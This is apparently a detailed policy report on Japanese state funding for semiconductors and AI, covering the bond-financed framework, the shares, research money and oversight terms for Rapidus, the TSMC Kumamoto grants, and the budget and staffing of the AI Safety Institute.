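The promise not to raise taxes is also only partly convincing. Other Japanese bridging bonds usually come with a new charge. An income tax surcharge helps repay the bonds for reconstruction after the 2011 earthquake, and a new contribution repays those for child support. The chip and AI bonds have no such charge, which supports the government's claim. For the green-transition bonds, however, fossil fuel importers will pay a levy from FY2028, and power companies will pay for emission allowances from FY2033. Both will probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

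So far the framework relies about equally on the two kinds of bonds. The government has planned ¥812.8 billion of chip and AI bonds, while green-transition money accounts for at least ¥804.8 billion of the ¥3.27 trillion budgeted by April 2026. The government decided on the carbon charges before it announced the framework, but the framework now uses money that those charges will have to repay, which leaves less for other ways of cutting emissions.

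Using the state's investment income for chips similarly leaves less money for other needs. From FY2016 to FY2022, the government could use income from the investment account's assets to repay the reconstruction bonds. The loan side of the programme has also helped to pay for defence, with ¥66.1 billion from its reserves in the FY2025 budget, according to the Ministry of Finance. With money set aside for chips until FY2050, the government would have to cut spending, borrow or raise taxes to meet the next such need.

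The investment account may also have to contribute much more than it does now. If the government issued ¥787.2 billion of chip and AI bonds every year from FY2026 to FY2030, it would owe about ¥4.0 trillion ($25 billion). Repaying that in equal parts over the following 20 years would take about ¥200 billion a year, plus about ¥93 billion of interest in the first year at the March 2026 rate. The first-year total would be roughly twice what the investment account paid in under the initial FY2025 budget. The account could probably cover this if NTT and the other companies maintain their dividends, but doing so would use money that the state now invests elsewhere.

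These arrangements don't threaten Japan's finances by themselves. The bonds planned for FY2026 equal less than 0.1% of the ¥1,145 trillion of ordinary government debt that the Ministry of Finance expects at the end of that year. The bigger concern is the precedent, because the government plans to copy the arrangements for other industries. The state can use its dividends only once, so each new scheme will need either another source of income or a new charge.

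### How far METI has answered its critics

The Ministry of Finance was criticising the earlier chip support, not the new bonds, because the government had not yet announced the framework. The ministry accepted that the state might have to help where private investors could not bear the risk. As a standard for such help, it quoted the economist Hiroshi Ohashi, who wrote in 2021 that industrial policy makes sense only when the benefit of correcting a market failure exceeds the harm from the government's own mistakes. He suggested asking whether temporary support would have a lasting effect, and whether it would bring wider benefits that the market could not.

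METI and the Ministry of Finance agree most on the use of shares and loans. The Ministry of Finance told its advisers that the state does not get a subsidy back and has little control over the company afterwards, whereas a shareholder can influence management and may earn a return. It saw a case for subsidies while a company was still doing research, but wanted the state to rely more on investment, loans and guarantees once mass production began. IPA's new powers follow this advice closely. But the change has been slow, with most of the money budgeted so far still meant for subsidies and research.

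The Ministry of Finance also wanted outside experts to check projects against fixed milestones, as they already did for research on next-generation chips. For advanced plants, companies mainly reported to METI once a year, and no outside body reviewed their progress. For the new investments, METI is relying on its expert committee and the outside advisers in the FY2026 draft, who are to examine the business, legal and financial risks. These checks cover the chipmaker that IPA invests in, the single company on which the state could lose the most, but they do not by themselves improve the oversight of ordinary plant subsidies.

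The ministry also complained about who keeps the profits. Companies that receive more than $150 million in direct American funding must pay some of it back if they earn far more than they forecast. In Japan, METI can claim a share of the profits from its main chip research programme for five years after the support ends, but the funds for chip plants had no such rule. The state's shares in Rapidus solve this problem for that company, but not for subsidised companies in which the state has no stake.

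The complaint about idle money still applies, because METI again plans to pay the largest item for FY2026, the ¥673.8 billion for chip and AI research, into a multi-year fund. At the March 2026 interest rate, a sum of that size costs the state about ¥16 billion ($98 million) for each year it goes unspent.

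## How much public money has Rapidus received, and in what form?

By early December 2026 the Japanese state had approved or paid up to ¥2,604 billion ($16.2 billion) for Rapidus. Up to ¥2,354 billion of that is for research the state commissions from the company, and the state used the other ¥250 billion to buy Rapidus shares. METI does not plan to start guaranteeing Rapidus's loans until FY2027.

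| Fiscal year | Commissioned research: approved ceiling | Shares: paid by IPA | Loan guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2022 | ¥70.0 billion | None | None |
| FY2023 | ¥260.0 billion | None | None |
| FY2024 | ¥590.0 billion | None | None |
| FY2025 | ¥802.5 billion | ¥100.0 billion | None |
| FY2026, to early December | ¥631.5 billion | ¥150.0 billion | None |
| **Total** | **¥2,354.0 billion** | **¥250.0 billion** | **None** |

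The research figures come from METI's April 2026 notice, which does not give the amounts NEDO, the research funding agency, has paid. About 87% of the money is for making the chips themselves, and the rest is for packaging, which connects finished chips and encloses them in a single unit.

News reports of the April approval gave different totals. *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News, 2026) gave ¥2,354 billion, which covers only research. *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (Jiji Press, 2026) gave ¥2,454 billion, which matches the research ceilings plus IPA's first share purchase. Both totals are out of date because IPA made a second share purchase in June.

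Only part of this money belongs to the ¥10 trillion framework. The ¥920 billion for FY2022 to FY2024 came from earlier funds. The share purchases certainly fall under the framework, and the later research ceilings probably do, judging by their dates. The share purchases and later ceilings total about ¥1.68 trillion, half of what the government had budgeted for the framework by April 2026.

### What the whole project should cost

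Rapidus now expects to invest ¥7 trillion ($44 billion), up from an earlier estimate of about ¥5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). According to METI's summary of its plan, the company will spend a little over ¥4 trillion on 2-nanometre chips (about ¥2.6 trillion on research and ¥1.6 trillion on production) and at least ¥3 trillion more on 1.4-nanometre chips and later generations. The ¥5 trillion and ¥7 trillion estimates may not cover the same work, so the increase isn't necessarily a cost overrun.

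| Source of money | Approved or raised by early December 2026 | Planned total |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned research | Up to ¥2,354 billion | About ¥2,650 billion, to FY2027 |
| Shares bought by IPA | ¥250 billion | ¥650 billion, to FY2029 |
| Shares bought by private investors | About ¥175 billion | About ¥1 trillion |
| Bank loans, with some state guarantees | None under the plan yet | ¥2 trillion or more, from FY2027 |
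| State buildings and equipment, exchanged for shares | None | Value not set, FY2027 to FY2028 |
| Rapidus's own revenue | None from mass production | Amount not set |

Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) put the company's capital at ¥424.95 billion after the June purchase, and the private total is calculated from that figure. In February 2026, 32 investors provided ¥167.6 billion of the private money. The state has therefore supplied 59% of the capital as well as the research money.

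The planned research money roughly equals the whole research cost of the 2-nanometre generation. Private investors and banks are joining mainly for the later stages, when Rapidus has to build up production and develop the next generation.

METI disclosed its plan to buy another ¥400 billion of Rapidus shares on 19 October 2026, at a meeting of advisers to the finance minister. It wants to invest ¥150 billion in FY2027, ¥150 billion in FY2028 and ¥100 billion in FY2029, according to *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026), a Jiji Press story published by Tuoi Tre News. Only the FY2027 amount is in a budget request so far. METI asked for it in August from the state's fiscal loan programme, and also requested tax breaks for Rapidus.

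The extra shares are meant to make bank lending possible. Rapidus plans to borrow about ¥2 trillion ($12 billion) but needs enough capital before banks will lend, as Kwon explains in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토* (2026). Shareholders bear losses before lenders do, so more capital makes the loans safer for banks. But the state would provide most of that capital and would also guarantee some of the loans.

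If everything goes to plan, the state will spend about ¥3.3 trillion ($21 billion) on Rapidus through research funding and share purchases. Guaranteeing ¥2 trillion of loans in full would raise its exposure to about ¥5.3 trillion ($33 billion), though this figure is illustrative because METI has not decided how much to guarantee. In that case, the shares and guarantees for this one company would use up about two-thirds of the ¥4 trillion that the framework sets aside for financial support.

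The buildings and equipment at Rapidus should not be added to these totals, because the research budget has presumably already covered much of their cost. NEDO owns them, according to METI's reference slides (METI, 2026).

### How METI selected Rapidus

METI held the open call required by the 2025 law for a month from 3 September 2025, and Rapidus was the only applicant, according to the ministry's published minutes. This is unsurprising, because METI had already approved up to ¥1.7 trillion of research for Rapidus, and a rival would have needed a credible plan for an equally advanced chip.

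A committee of outside experts reviewed the application, meeting in private on 14 October to protect the company's trade secrets. It compared the plans for improving the transistors and raising the yield (the share of chips that work) with what it could learn about other manufacturers. It also examined which customers might place orders, when, and for how much. The committee found that Rapidus met every criterion, but its report, which METI published, acknowledged that the company was not yet assured of customers. METI selected Rapidus on 21 November 2025.

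METI left the transistor measurements, the yields and the state of talks with possible customers out of the published version of the plan to avoid weakening Rapidus against its competitors. This is a normal concern for a chipmaker, but without this information taxpayers have to rely on the committee's judgement.

### What the state got for its shares

IPA's first ¥100 billion bought 11.5% of the votes in Rapidus, although it made up about 36% of the company's capital at the time. The state deliberately capped IPA's share of the votes at one percentage point above that of the largest private shareholder, which is enough to make IPA the largest voting shareholder. The rest of IPA's shares carry no votes in normal times.

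The committee wanted Rapidus to be able to decide quickly. It also worried that too much state control could put off customers and investors for political or diplomatic reasons. The company's chief financial officer told reporters after the February investment that private shareholders hold more than 80% of the votes.

In a crisis, IPA can convert its non-voting shares and take two-thirds of the votes, or as close to that as possible. Two-thirds is enough to pass special resolutions, which Japanese companies need for their most important decisions. According to the rules that METI put into force in February 2026, at least one of these problems must first arise:

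- Rapidus is likely to become insolvent in the short to medium term, even after trying to improve its business.
- Its main executives are unable to do their jobs for a long period.
- It has falsified its accounts, broken the law, seriously breached a contract or lied to the government.

IPA must also have discussed the problem with the company and found no prospect of improvement. The industry minister has to agree before IPA converts the shares.

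One of IPA's shares is a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions such as dissolving the company or changing its articles of association. IPA can use the veto, with the minister's consent, if a decision would threaten economic security or the aims of chip policy. METI gives technology leaks as an example of such a threat.

The state pays the same price per share as private investors, even though it funded the research that gives those shares much of their value. It has the same rights as they do to dividends and to any assets left if the company closes.

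### When could the state stop paying or sell?

METI can stop the research money at the end of any fiscal year. Outside experts review Rapidus's progress before the ministry approves the next year's plan and ceiling, and they judged progress sufficient in 2026. METI says its wider support in FY2027 and FY2028 will depend on technical progress and how much Rapidus raises from private sources.

The expert committee also asked the government to monitor Rapidus regularly and demand changes to the plan when necessary. The checks cover transistor performance, yield, hiring, sales efforts, competitors and the company's accounts. METI has not published the yield or number of customers that Rapidus must reach to keep its support.

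It would be politically hard for the state to stop investing. Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa promised in April 2026 to "spare no effort" in supporting the plan, Jiji Press reported, and he has called Rapidus a national project that must succeed. The crisis rules are also designed for rescue. They let the state take control of a failing company and try to turn it around, but they do not require the state to stop investing.

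The state's most likely opportunity to sell its shares is a stock market listing, which Rapidus plans for around FY2031. The published share terms do not set a date or minimum price for a sale. If the listing is late, the state will probably have to hold its stake for longer.

### Is Rapidus on schedule?

Rapidus has met its early technical milestones, but the harder ones are still ahead. These are the main dates in the plan that METI approved:

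| Due | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Second half of FY2025 | Early design kit for the first customers |
| Second half of FY2026 | Full design kit |
| Second half of FY2027 | Mass production of 2-nanometre chips |
| First half of FY2028 | Mass production of advanced packages |
| Around FY2029 | Positive cash flow from operations |
| Around FY2031 | Positive cash flow after investment, and a stock market listing |

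Rapidus learned to make 2-nanometre chips with the American company IBM, which developed the underlying technology. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to IBM's site in Albany, New York, and then began bringing them back to set up a pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido. In December 2024 it received a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. It started the pilot line in April 2025, and that July made 2-nanometre transistors there and confirmed that they worked.

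A working transistor is an important step, but a modern processor contains billions of them, and a factory has to make such processors consistently with few defects. Rapidus is therefore spending FY2026 raising its yield, and METI has given it a target for defect density. The ministry has not published the target or the results.

Rapidus released its early design kit on time in December 2025. The kit contains the rules and component models that chip designers need to design for the factory's process. The full version is due by the end of March 2027. Rapidus opened a chip analysis centre in April 2026, and its packaging prototype line went into full operation, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). In its progress report that month, METI described the research and finances as on plan.

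Rapidus has made less visible progress with customers. METI reported in April that the company was in talks with more than 60 firms and had given rough price estimates to about 10 of them. Atsuyoshi Koike, the chief executive, said after the February investment that customers would probably make announcements in the second half of 2026. He said most of the firms were foreign and wanted chips for AI, high-performance computing or robots. Talks and estimates don't commit a firm to buy, and a company designing a 2-nanometre chip must spend heavily before its first order.

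The government is also paying to create demand for Rapidus's services. It has budgeted ¥130.6 billion ($810 million) for a public centre where companies can design advanced chips, due to open in the second half of FY2026. The centre will offer tested circuit designs for Rapidus's process, which METI hopes will encourage companies to use it. The ministry will also give Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to ¥76 billion to develop AI chips that Rapidus is expected to make, according to gmt8press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026). The ¥2.6 trillion for Rapidus itself excludes all of this money. Orders that depend on such support would be weak evidence that the company can compete without it.

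### The case for the bet

The government's main argument is economic security. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wrote in February 2026 that generative AI and AI-driven robots depend on next-generation chips, and that these chips will shape the future of Japan's economy. In remarks published by METI, Akazawa argued at the opening of the analysis centre that Japan should make such chips itself because industries of every kind will need them as they adopt AI.

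Japan has no other company preparing to make 2-nanometre chips, so without Rapidus it would have to keep buying them from abroad. A domestic factory would be especially valuable if a conflict or trade dispute cut off supplies from Taiwan. But Rapidus expects most of its early customers to be foreign, so much of its output could already be promised to them if a crisis came. Japan would at least have the equipment and engineers, which it could not assemble quickly in an emergency.

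In 2025 Rapidus estimated that the world supply of 2-nanometre chips would fall 10–30% short of demand in FY2030, and METI says other forecasts show a similar gap. Large manufacturers tend to favour large orders, while Rapidus wants to win customers who need specialised chips quickly. Chip factories usually process wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, in batches for some steps. Rapidus processes them one at a time at every step, which should let its engineers learn from each result sooner and finish chips faster.

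The semiconductor board of JEITA (2026), Japan's electronics industry association, wrote in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* that the Chitose site had started smoothly and had made a 2-nanometre prototype. It contrasted current policy with earlier Japanese efforts that critics had mocked as too slow and too small. JEITA's members include companies that stand to gain from chip subsidies, so its favourable assessment is not neutral.

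METI also points to benefits for Hokkaido. By February 2026, 51 chip-related companies had decided to open offices or other sites in and around Chitose. Rapidus employed about 950 people in Hokkaido at the end of 2025, including temporary staff, and more than 2,200 people a day worked on construction. The construction jobs will end when the factory is finished, and the other jobs depend on whether Rapidus finds customers.

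### The case against it

Rapidus has never mass-produced a chip. Koike compared the project to climbing a mountain and said that neither managers nor staff thought they had got past the first of its ten stages. The business journalist Yokoyama saw high hurdles in raising money and finding customers, and thought that Rapidus had yet to win the private sector's full confidence (*〈政府出資は4000億円へ〉国の強力支援を正当化する｢究極の顧客｣､ラピダスが挑む2ナノ半導体量産化という高い山*, September 2026). In June 2025, METI had likewise listed finance, the move to mass production and customers as the project's remaining challenges.

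METI cites the ¥167.6 billion that investors put in in February, well above the expected ¥130 billion, as evidence of private confidence. That is encouraging, but the average was only about ¥5 billion per investor, and all the private capital raised so far would cover 2.5% of the project's planned cost.

TSMC began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, about two years before Rapidus plans to, and the American chip designer AMD is already using that process for a new server processor. According to press reports collected by METI, TSMC may build three more 2-nanometre plants in Taiwan, which could add 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Samsung may expand its planned output in Texas from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. If these plans go ahead, they could fill some of the supply gap that Rapidus is counting on.

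METI replied in April 2026 that neither demand nor competition had changed enough to require a new plan. Demand has grown fast, and in May an industry forecast put world chip sales in 2026 at $1.5 trillion, about 90% more than in 2025. But much of that growth is in memory chips, while Rapidus makes logic chips, whose sales were forecast to rise 37%. That may still be enough to support a new manufacturer, especially if customers want an alternative to TSMC, but they would have to trust an untested factory to make chips that are expensive to design.

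Some critics object to the scale of the state's commitment. In February 2025 the Communist lawmaker Tatsumi challenged the chip funds in the Diet's budget committee, where Tatsumi presented a handout listing ¥920 billion for Rapidus and asked whether more would follow. The ceiling on research funding has since risen to more than two and a half times that amount. METI defends the spending by saying that it releases the money in stages, has experts check each stage and expects private investors to take on more of the cost. So far the state has released the money in stages and had experts check them, but most of the private money has yet to arrive.

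Tatsumi's handout also lists the members of METI's advisory council on chip strategy, which was chaired by Tetsuro Higashi, who is also the chairman of Rapidus. Koike sits on the government's newer working group on AI and chips, which helps to plan future investment, alongside executives from other companies and AISI's director, Akiko Murakami. Rapidus's leaders have therefore had a voice in the policy that funds the company. Governments need advice from industry, and a different committee reviewed Rapidus's application, but the leaders' involvement makes it more important for the reviewers to be independent and to publish as much of their reasoning as they can.

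## What did TSMC's Kumamoto plants receive, and on what terms?

The Japanese government has promised TSMC's two plants in Kumamoto up to ¥1,208 billion ($7.5 billion) in grants, which can cover at most half of the eligible cost of building and equipping them. In return, TSMC's subsidiary JASM has to make chips there for at least ten years and try to raise output when chips are in short supply. METI approved both grants before the government announced the framework in November 2024, so neither should count towards the ¥10 trillion. TSMC now wants to make far more advanced chips at the second plant, and any extra money for that would probably count.

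| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| METI's approval | 17 June 2022 | 24 February 2024 |
| Grant ceiling | ¥476 billion ($3.0 billion) | ¥732 billion ($4.5 billion) |
| Planned investment | $8.6 billion | $13.9 billion, of which $12.2 billion eligible |
| Original chips | 22/28 and 12/16 nanometres | 6 and 12 nanometres, plus 40 nanometres without support |
| Original monthly capacity | 55,000 wafers | 48,000 wafers, plus 15,000 without support |
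| Plan since October 2026 | 45,000 wafers at 22/28 nanometres | 6,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, as a first phase |
| Start | First shipment in December 2024 | Production due in December 2028 |

The original figures come from METI's summaries of the approved plans, and the revised ones from Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

TSMC was to hold about 86.5% of JASM once the owners had put in their capital for the second plant. Sony's chip subsidiary was to hold about 6%, the car parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. In 2022 Sony had held just under 20% and Denso more than 10%, so the Japanese partners' share has fallen as the project has expanded.

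### Who qualifies, and for how much?

The grants were made under a law to promote 5G mobile networks, which the Diet amended in December 2021 so that the state could help pay for chip plants. To qualify, a chip must be one that 5G systems need to process large amounts of data quickly, and limited capacity worldwide must make its production in Japan especially important, according to METI's outline of the law. In JASM's case, the closest wires above the transistors must also be no more than 100 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. This limit is probably why the grant for the second plant left out 40-nanometre chips. Makers of chip materials and equipment cannot use the scheme.

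A company submits its plan to METI and has to show that it can carry the plan out, keep producing for a set period, protect its technology and contribute to a stable supply in Japan. If METI certifies the plan, the company applies for a grant from NEDO, the research funding agency that runs the fund. NEDO sets a limit for each year and normally pays only after checking what the company has spent.

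Eligible costs include buildings, machinery and design work, but not land, wages or travel. Asked about canteens and tennis courts, METI says in its guidance for applicants that it supports only facilities needed for production.

The ceilings are in yen, but the planned investment is in dollars. The ¥476 billion ceiling equals half of $8.6 billion only at about ¥111 to the dollar, and the ¥732 billion ceiling equals half of $12.2 billion only at ¥120. At today's rate, the ceilings are 34% and 37% of the planned investment. TSMC pays some of its costs in yen and spent part of the money when the yen was stronger, so the state's real share is probably between those figures and half.

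JASM also asked for interest subsidies and for low-cost public loans made through banks. The published plans give no amounts for either, so total state support may exceed the grant ceilings.

### What does TSMC owe in return?

JASM must report every year on whether it is using the subsidised equipment as planned. During the equipment's official service life, JASM needs NEDO's permission to sell it, rent it out or use it as security for a loan, and NEDO can claim part of any proceeds.

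The duty to supply chips in a shortage is much weaker. JASM promises to run the plant harder and work to increase output. If the Japanese government asks, TSMC will discuss in good faith how to supply more to customers in Japan. Both promises apply only within the law and existing contracts, and METI's summaries give no quantity or deadline. Chip plants already tend to run close to full capacity in a shortage, and customers abroad may have contracts for some of the output. Japan is better protected by JASM's expectation that it will sell mainly to Japanese customers in normal times.

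The penalties for breaking the terms are stricter. METI can withdraw its certification and decide how much of the grant the company must return. NEDO can itself cancel a grant if the company misuses the money, files false reports or breaks the conditions. Under the fund's METI-approved rules, the company then normally owes an extra 10.95% of the amount it must return for each year since it received the money. A company that had to return ¥100 billion after five years would owe about ¥155 billion in total. The surcharge does not apply if a disaster or another change in circumstances has made the project unnecessary.

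A company that has never made such chips must apply together with an experienced manufacturer, and both are liable for any repayment. JASM had not shipped a chip when METI approved either plan, and TSMC is a party to both plans. NEDO should therefore be able to claim any repayment from TSMC itself.

TSMC does not have to share its profits from these grants. NEDO introduced a profit-sharing rule in August 2025, after the Ministry of Finance complained that the fund lacked one, but the rule covers only new grants, not amendments to old ones. If NEDO treats the change at the second plant as an amendment, TSMC could receive a larger grant and still keep all the profit.

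### How much has the state paid?

NEDO paid ¥831.1 billion ($5.2 billion) from the fund between FY2022 and FY2025, but its figures combine payments to JASM with those to the memory-chip makers Micron and Kioxia.

| Fiscal year | Paid to all companies |
|---|---|
| FY2022 | ¥60.7 billion |
| FY2023 | ¥288.5 billion |
| FY2024 | ¥259.0 billion |
| FY2025 | ¥222.9 billion |

JASM must have received at least about ¥150 billion by March 2025. NEDO had paid ¥608 billion in total by then, and the other four plans approved by that date could receive at most ¥456 billion between them. JASM probably received much more than the minimum, because its first plant was already shipping chips.

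According to METI's list of grants, Micron can receive up to ¥713 billion for three projects in Hiroshima, and Kioxia and its American partner can receive up to ¥243 billion for two projects in Mie and Iwate. JASM accounts for 56% of the total.

### Why did the plan for the second plant change?

In October 2025 JASM signed a contract with the town of Kikuyo that marked the start of construction, TechNode (2025) reported. At that point it still planned to start making 6-nanometre chips by the end of 2027. On 5 February 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told Prime Minister Takaichi that the company wanted to make 3-nanometre chips instead, because of the spread of generative AI. Takaichi supported the idea.

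Under the scheme, a company needs new approval to change the type of chip, start later, cut capacity or receive more aid. METI approved the new plan on 16 October 2026. Production is now due about a year after the original date for the first shipment. Taiwan's economy minister had said in August that an earthquake affected progress on the plant, according to 三立新聞網's *台積JASM二廠興建受大震影響？* (2026). The new process may also account for some of the delay, since it needs different equipment.

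The approved capacity is an eighth of the original 48,000 wafers a month. METI attributes the cut to the move to higher-performance products. A 3-nanometre wafer is worth far more than a 6-nanometre one, so the value of the output will fall by much less than the number of wafers. TSMC intends to expand the plant later if it gets more support, and Newtalk reports that the final capacity depends on how much the government pays. This gives TSMC a strong bargaining position, because the government has already endorsed the plant without knowing its final size.

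The second plant is likely to cost the state more than first planned. In February, Financial News' *TSMC to Mass-Produce 3-Nanometer Chips at Second Plant in Japan* (2026) put the expected investment at about $17 billion, up from $12.2 billion. As an illustration, if all of that were eligible and the state again covered half, the subsidy ceiling would be about ¥1,370 billion at today's exchange rate, almost twice the present one. METI has included money for the plant in its FY2027 budget request, but reports of the October approval mention no ceiling other than the original ¥732 billion.

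The planned plant would be a large step for Japan, where no company makes 3-nanometre chips. It could also compete with Rapidus for customers who want advanced chips from a Japanese factory. TSMC already mass-produces 2-nanometre chips, so the Prime Minister's Office exaggerated when it welcomed the plan as bringing the world's most advanced chip factory to Japan, in a message quoted by Courthouse News (2026).

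### Do the grants count towards the ¥10 trillion?

The original grants should not count toward the ¥10 trillion framework. The supplementary budgets for FY2021 to FY2023 provided ¥1,699 billion for chip plants, which covers the ¥1,664 billion total of the six grants METI had approved by February 2024, including both of JASM's. The government had therefore budgeted the money before the framework existed.

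The FY2024 supplementary budget then added the framework's ¥471.4 billion to the same fund. Micron's latest grant, with a ceiling of ¥500 billion approved in September 2025, needs all of that and most of the roughly ¥35 billion left over from the earlier budgets. According to the METI and NEDO overview of the fund, past payments and those planned up to FY2029 total ¥2,164 billion, the same as the seven ceilings combined. That leaves only about ¥6 billion of the fund's total budget, so a larger grant for JASM needs new money.

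METI records that Takaichi told the Diet on 24 February 2026 that the government was using the framework for JASM as well as Rapidus. That would be accurate if she meant new money for the 3-nanometre plan. But old and new money are in the same fund, so the government could also count some of JASM's original grants as part of the framework. The ¥10 trillion would then include money the government had promised before it announced the framework.

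### What are the chips for?

The first plant mainly makes chips for cars, cameras and industrial equipment. The government approved it in 2022, during a global chip shortage, and industry minister Koichi Hagiuda wanted to secure a stable supply, The Japan Times (2022) reported. The choice of partners also reflects the plant's focus on cameras and cars. Sony's image sensors need a logic chip to process the signals from the light-sensitive layer, and Denso needs chips to control car parts.

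TSMC and Sony originally planned to make only 22- and 28-nanometre chips, to meet demand for specialty technologies, according to TIPLO's *TSMC to build new plant in Japan* (2021). These are processes adapted to uses such as sensors or car electronics, where making transistors as small as possible is not the main concern. The plan later grew to include 12/16-nanometre chips, but JASM dropped that part in October 2026.

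Some of these chips may run small AI programs, for example to recognise objects in a camera image, but the large models that most people mean by AI run on much more advanced processors. Calling the ¥476 billion for the first plant AI spending is therefore misleading. The label fits the ¥732 billion for the second plant better, since METI expects 3-nanometre chips to be used in generative AI and vehicles. But the ministry approved that sum for 6- and 12-nanometre chips, and the plant will not make any chips for another two years.

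In August 2026, Sony and TSMC announced a separate sensor venture in Kumamoto with ¥747 billion of investment, according to Fukuoka Now's *Sony and TSMC establish ¥747 billion Kumamoto sensor venture* (2026). The venture will make image sensors for smartphones from 2029, and the companies are considering uses for them in robots and vehicles.

### What has Kumamoto gained?

Chip output in Kyushu, the island where Kumamoto lies, has risen 60% since TSMC announced its expansion there, and investment and hiring have also grown sharply. But Wang (2026) reported in *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* that local companies have won only a limited share of the extra spending. Some of the growth would have happened without TSMC, because Sony and other chipmakers already had plants in the region and world demand was rising.

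The terms of the grants do little to help local suppliers. JASM aims to buy at least half of its indirect materials from a "local supply chain". The plan for the second plant defines this as companies that manufacture or process goods anywhere in Japan, including foreign-owned ones, so JASM could meet the target without buying anything from a Kumamoto firm.

A survey by the Development Bank of Japan gives clearer evidence of an investment boom. Manufacturers in Kyushu increased their capital spending by 80.3% in FY2023, compared with 13.2% nationally. For FY2024 they planned to keep spending at about that high level, with a further increase of 3.6%, while manufacturers nationally planned an increase of 23.1%. According to METI, 86 companies had announced by November 2024 that they would move to Kumamoto or expand there.

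Each plant was to employ about 1,700 people, with 800 of the combined 3,400 coming from Taiwan, though the smaller first phase of the second plant may need fewer staff. If JASM hires all 3,400 and receives both grants in full, the state will have paid about ¥355 million ($2.2 million) per direct job. That would be very expensive for a jobs programme, but the government's main reason for the grants is to secure a supply of chips.

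Indirect effects make the return look better. Kyushu Financial Group, a regional banking company, estimated in 2023 that Kumamoto's whole electronic device industry would create 10,700 jobs between 2022 and 2031 and raise annual pay in the prefecture by ¥380,000 per employee. In 2024 it estimated that the industry would add ¥5.6 trillion to the prefecture's economic output over ten years. These forecasts come from a group whose banks benefit from local growth. They include plants owned by Sony and Mitsubishi Electric, and they assumed the old plan for JASM's second plant. Higher pay also raises costs for other local employers, who compete with the chipmakers for staff.

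The town of Kikuyo, where JASM is based, has gained enough tax revenue to make lunches free at its eight primary and lower secondary schools since April 2025. In addition to the grants to JASM, the state allocated ¥8.1 billion from the FY2023 and FY2024 supplementary budgets for infrastructure in Kumamoto, with ¥7.0 billion for roads and the rest for sewers and industrial water. JASM has promised to replenish more groundwater than it uses, according to insideHPC's *TSMC Opens JASM Chip Fab Subsidiary in Japan* (2024).

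## How much money and how many staff does the AI Safety Institute have?

AISI has about 30 staff, but only about 20 of them work exclusively for it. Its funding has grown much faster than its workforce. The FY2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion ($55 million), 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million ($2.4 million). Both sums were one-off additions, and in April 2026 the government was still looking for stable funding to follow them.

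| Fiscal year | Initial budget | Supplementary budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | No separate figure for AISI | ¥380 million | No dated count |
| FY2025 | No separate figure; ¥600 million for AI safety as a whole | ¥8.8 billion | 31, including shared posts |
| FY2026 | No separate figure; ¥1.1 billion for AI governance as a whole | No confirmed figure | Target of 60 |
| FY2027 | Request stage, with no confirmed figure for AISI | Not yet due | No target |

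The count of 31 comes from the Cabinet Office of Japan and includes people who also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a public research institute. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果*, a set of AISI Japan slides from 22 January 2026, gives the split between full-time and shared posts. At the end of March 2026, AISI Japan still put its staff at about 30. It has since merged its six teams into three groups, according to its July 2026 overview, which gives no new headcount. The number may have risen over the summer, because the government wanted ministries to lend AISI Japan more people by July.

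### Does AISI have a regular budget?

IPA's operating grant presumably covers at least part of AISI's everyday costs. A ministry normally pays such a grant as one sum, and the agency divides it among its tasks. The government's yearly summaries of AI spending don't show how much of the grant goes to AISI.

The FY2025 summary gives no amount for AISI. It lists ¥600 million ($3.7 million) for AI safety as a whole, including ¥240 million for the communications ministry's work on disinformation, digital literacy and a study of AI governance. It does not itemise the remaining amount, about ¥360 million. AISI's regular funding could be larger than that, because the summary leaves out spending when officials cannot separate the AI part from the rest of a programme.

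According to the summary of ministries' requests, the Cabinet Office asked for what appears to be ¥680 million ($4.2 million) for FY2026 so that AISI and its partner institutes could help secure AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The approved budget seems to leave too little for this. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* lists ¥1.1 billion ($6.8 million) for AI governance. About ¥800 million of this is for the education ministry's research on making generative AI transparent and reliable, and about ¥100 million is for studies under the AI Promotion Act, which leaves about ¥200 million for everything else.

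The government probably moved the work into the FY2025 supplementary budget instead. METI wrote in January 2026 that it was bringing AISI's expansion forward, and its project plan covers the security of AI agents. Adding the ¥680 million to the ¥8.8 billion would therefore probably count the same work twice.

The initial FY2027 budget will show whether AISI's larger funding is permanent. If it doesn't include several billion yen for AISI, the institute will have to shrink its projects or hope for another supplementary budget.

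### Where does the ¥8.8 billion go?

The money reaches AISI through the Cabinet Office, METI and IPA. The transfer to METI was set for 30 January 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. AISI commissions companies to do much of the work, and the research institute AIST also receives a commission, for work on robot safety.

The money passes through METI because METI supervises IPA and the Cabinet Office does not, although the Cabinet Office may later become a joint supervisor. METI's chart of the route shows only private companies as final recipients, and its plan covers only some of the work, so AIST's commission may belong to a different part of the ¥8.8 billion.

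The Cabinet Office has not broken the sum down by project. It intends the money to pay for:

- methods for checking whether AI systems produce safe output in Japanese, which AISI will offer to companies;
- safety guidelines for AI agents, and a tool for checking whether agents behave properly;
- AIST's research on robots that work alongside people, including guidelines and preparation for an international standard;
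- a study of how to test advanced models, agents and robots for safety and security before their release.

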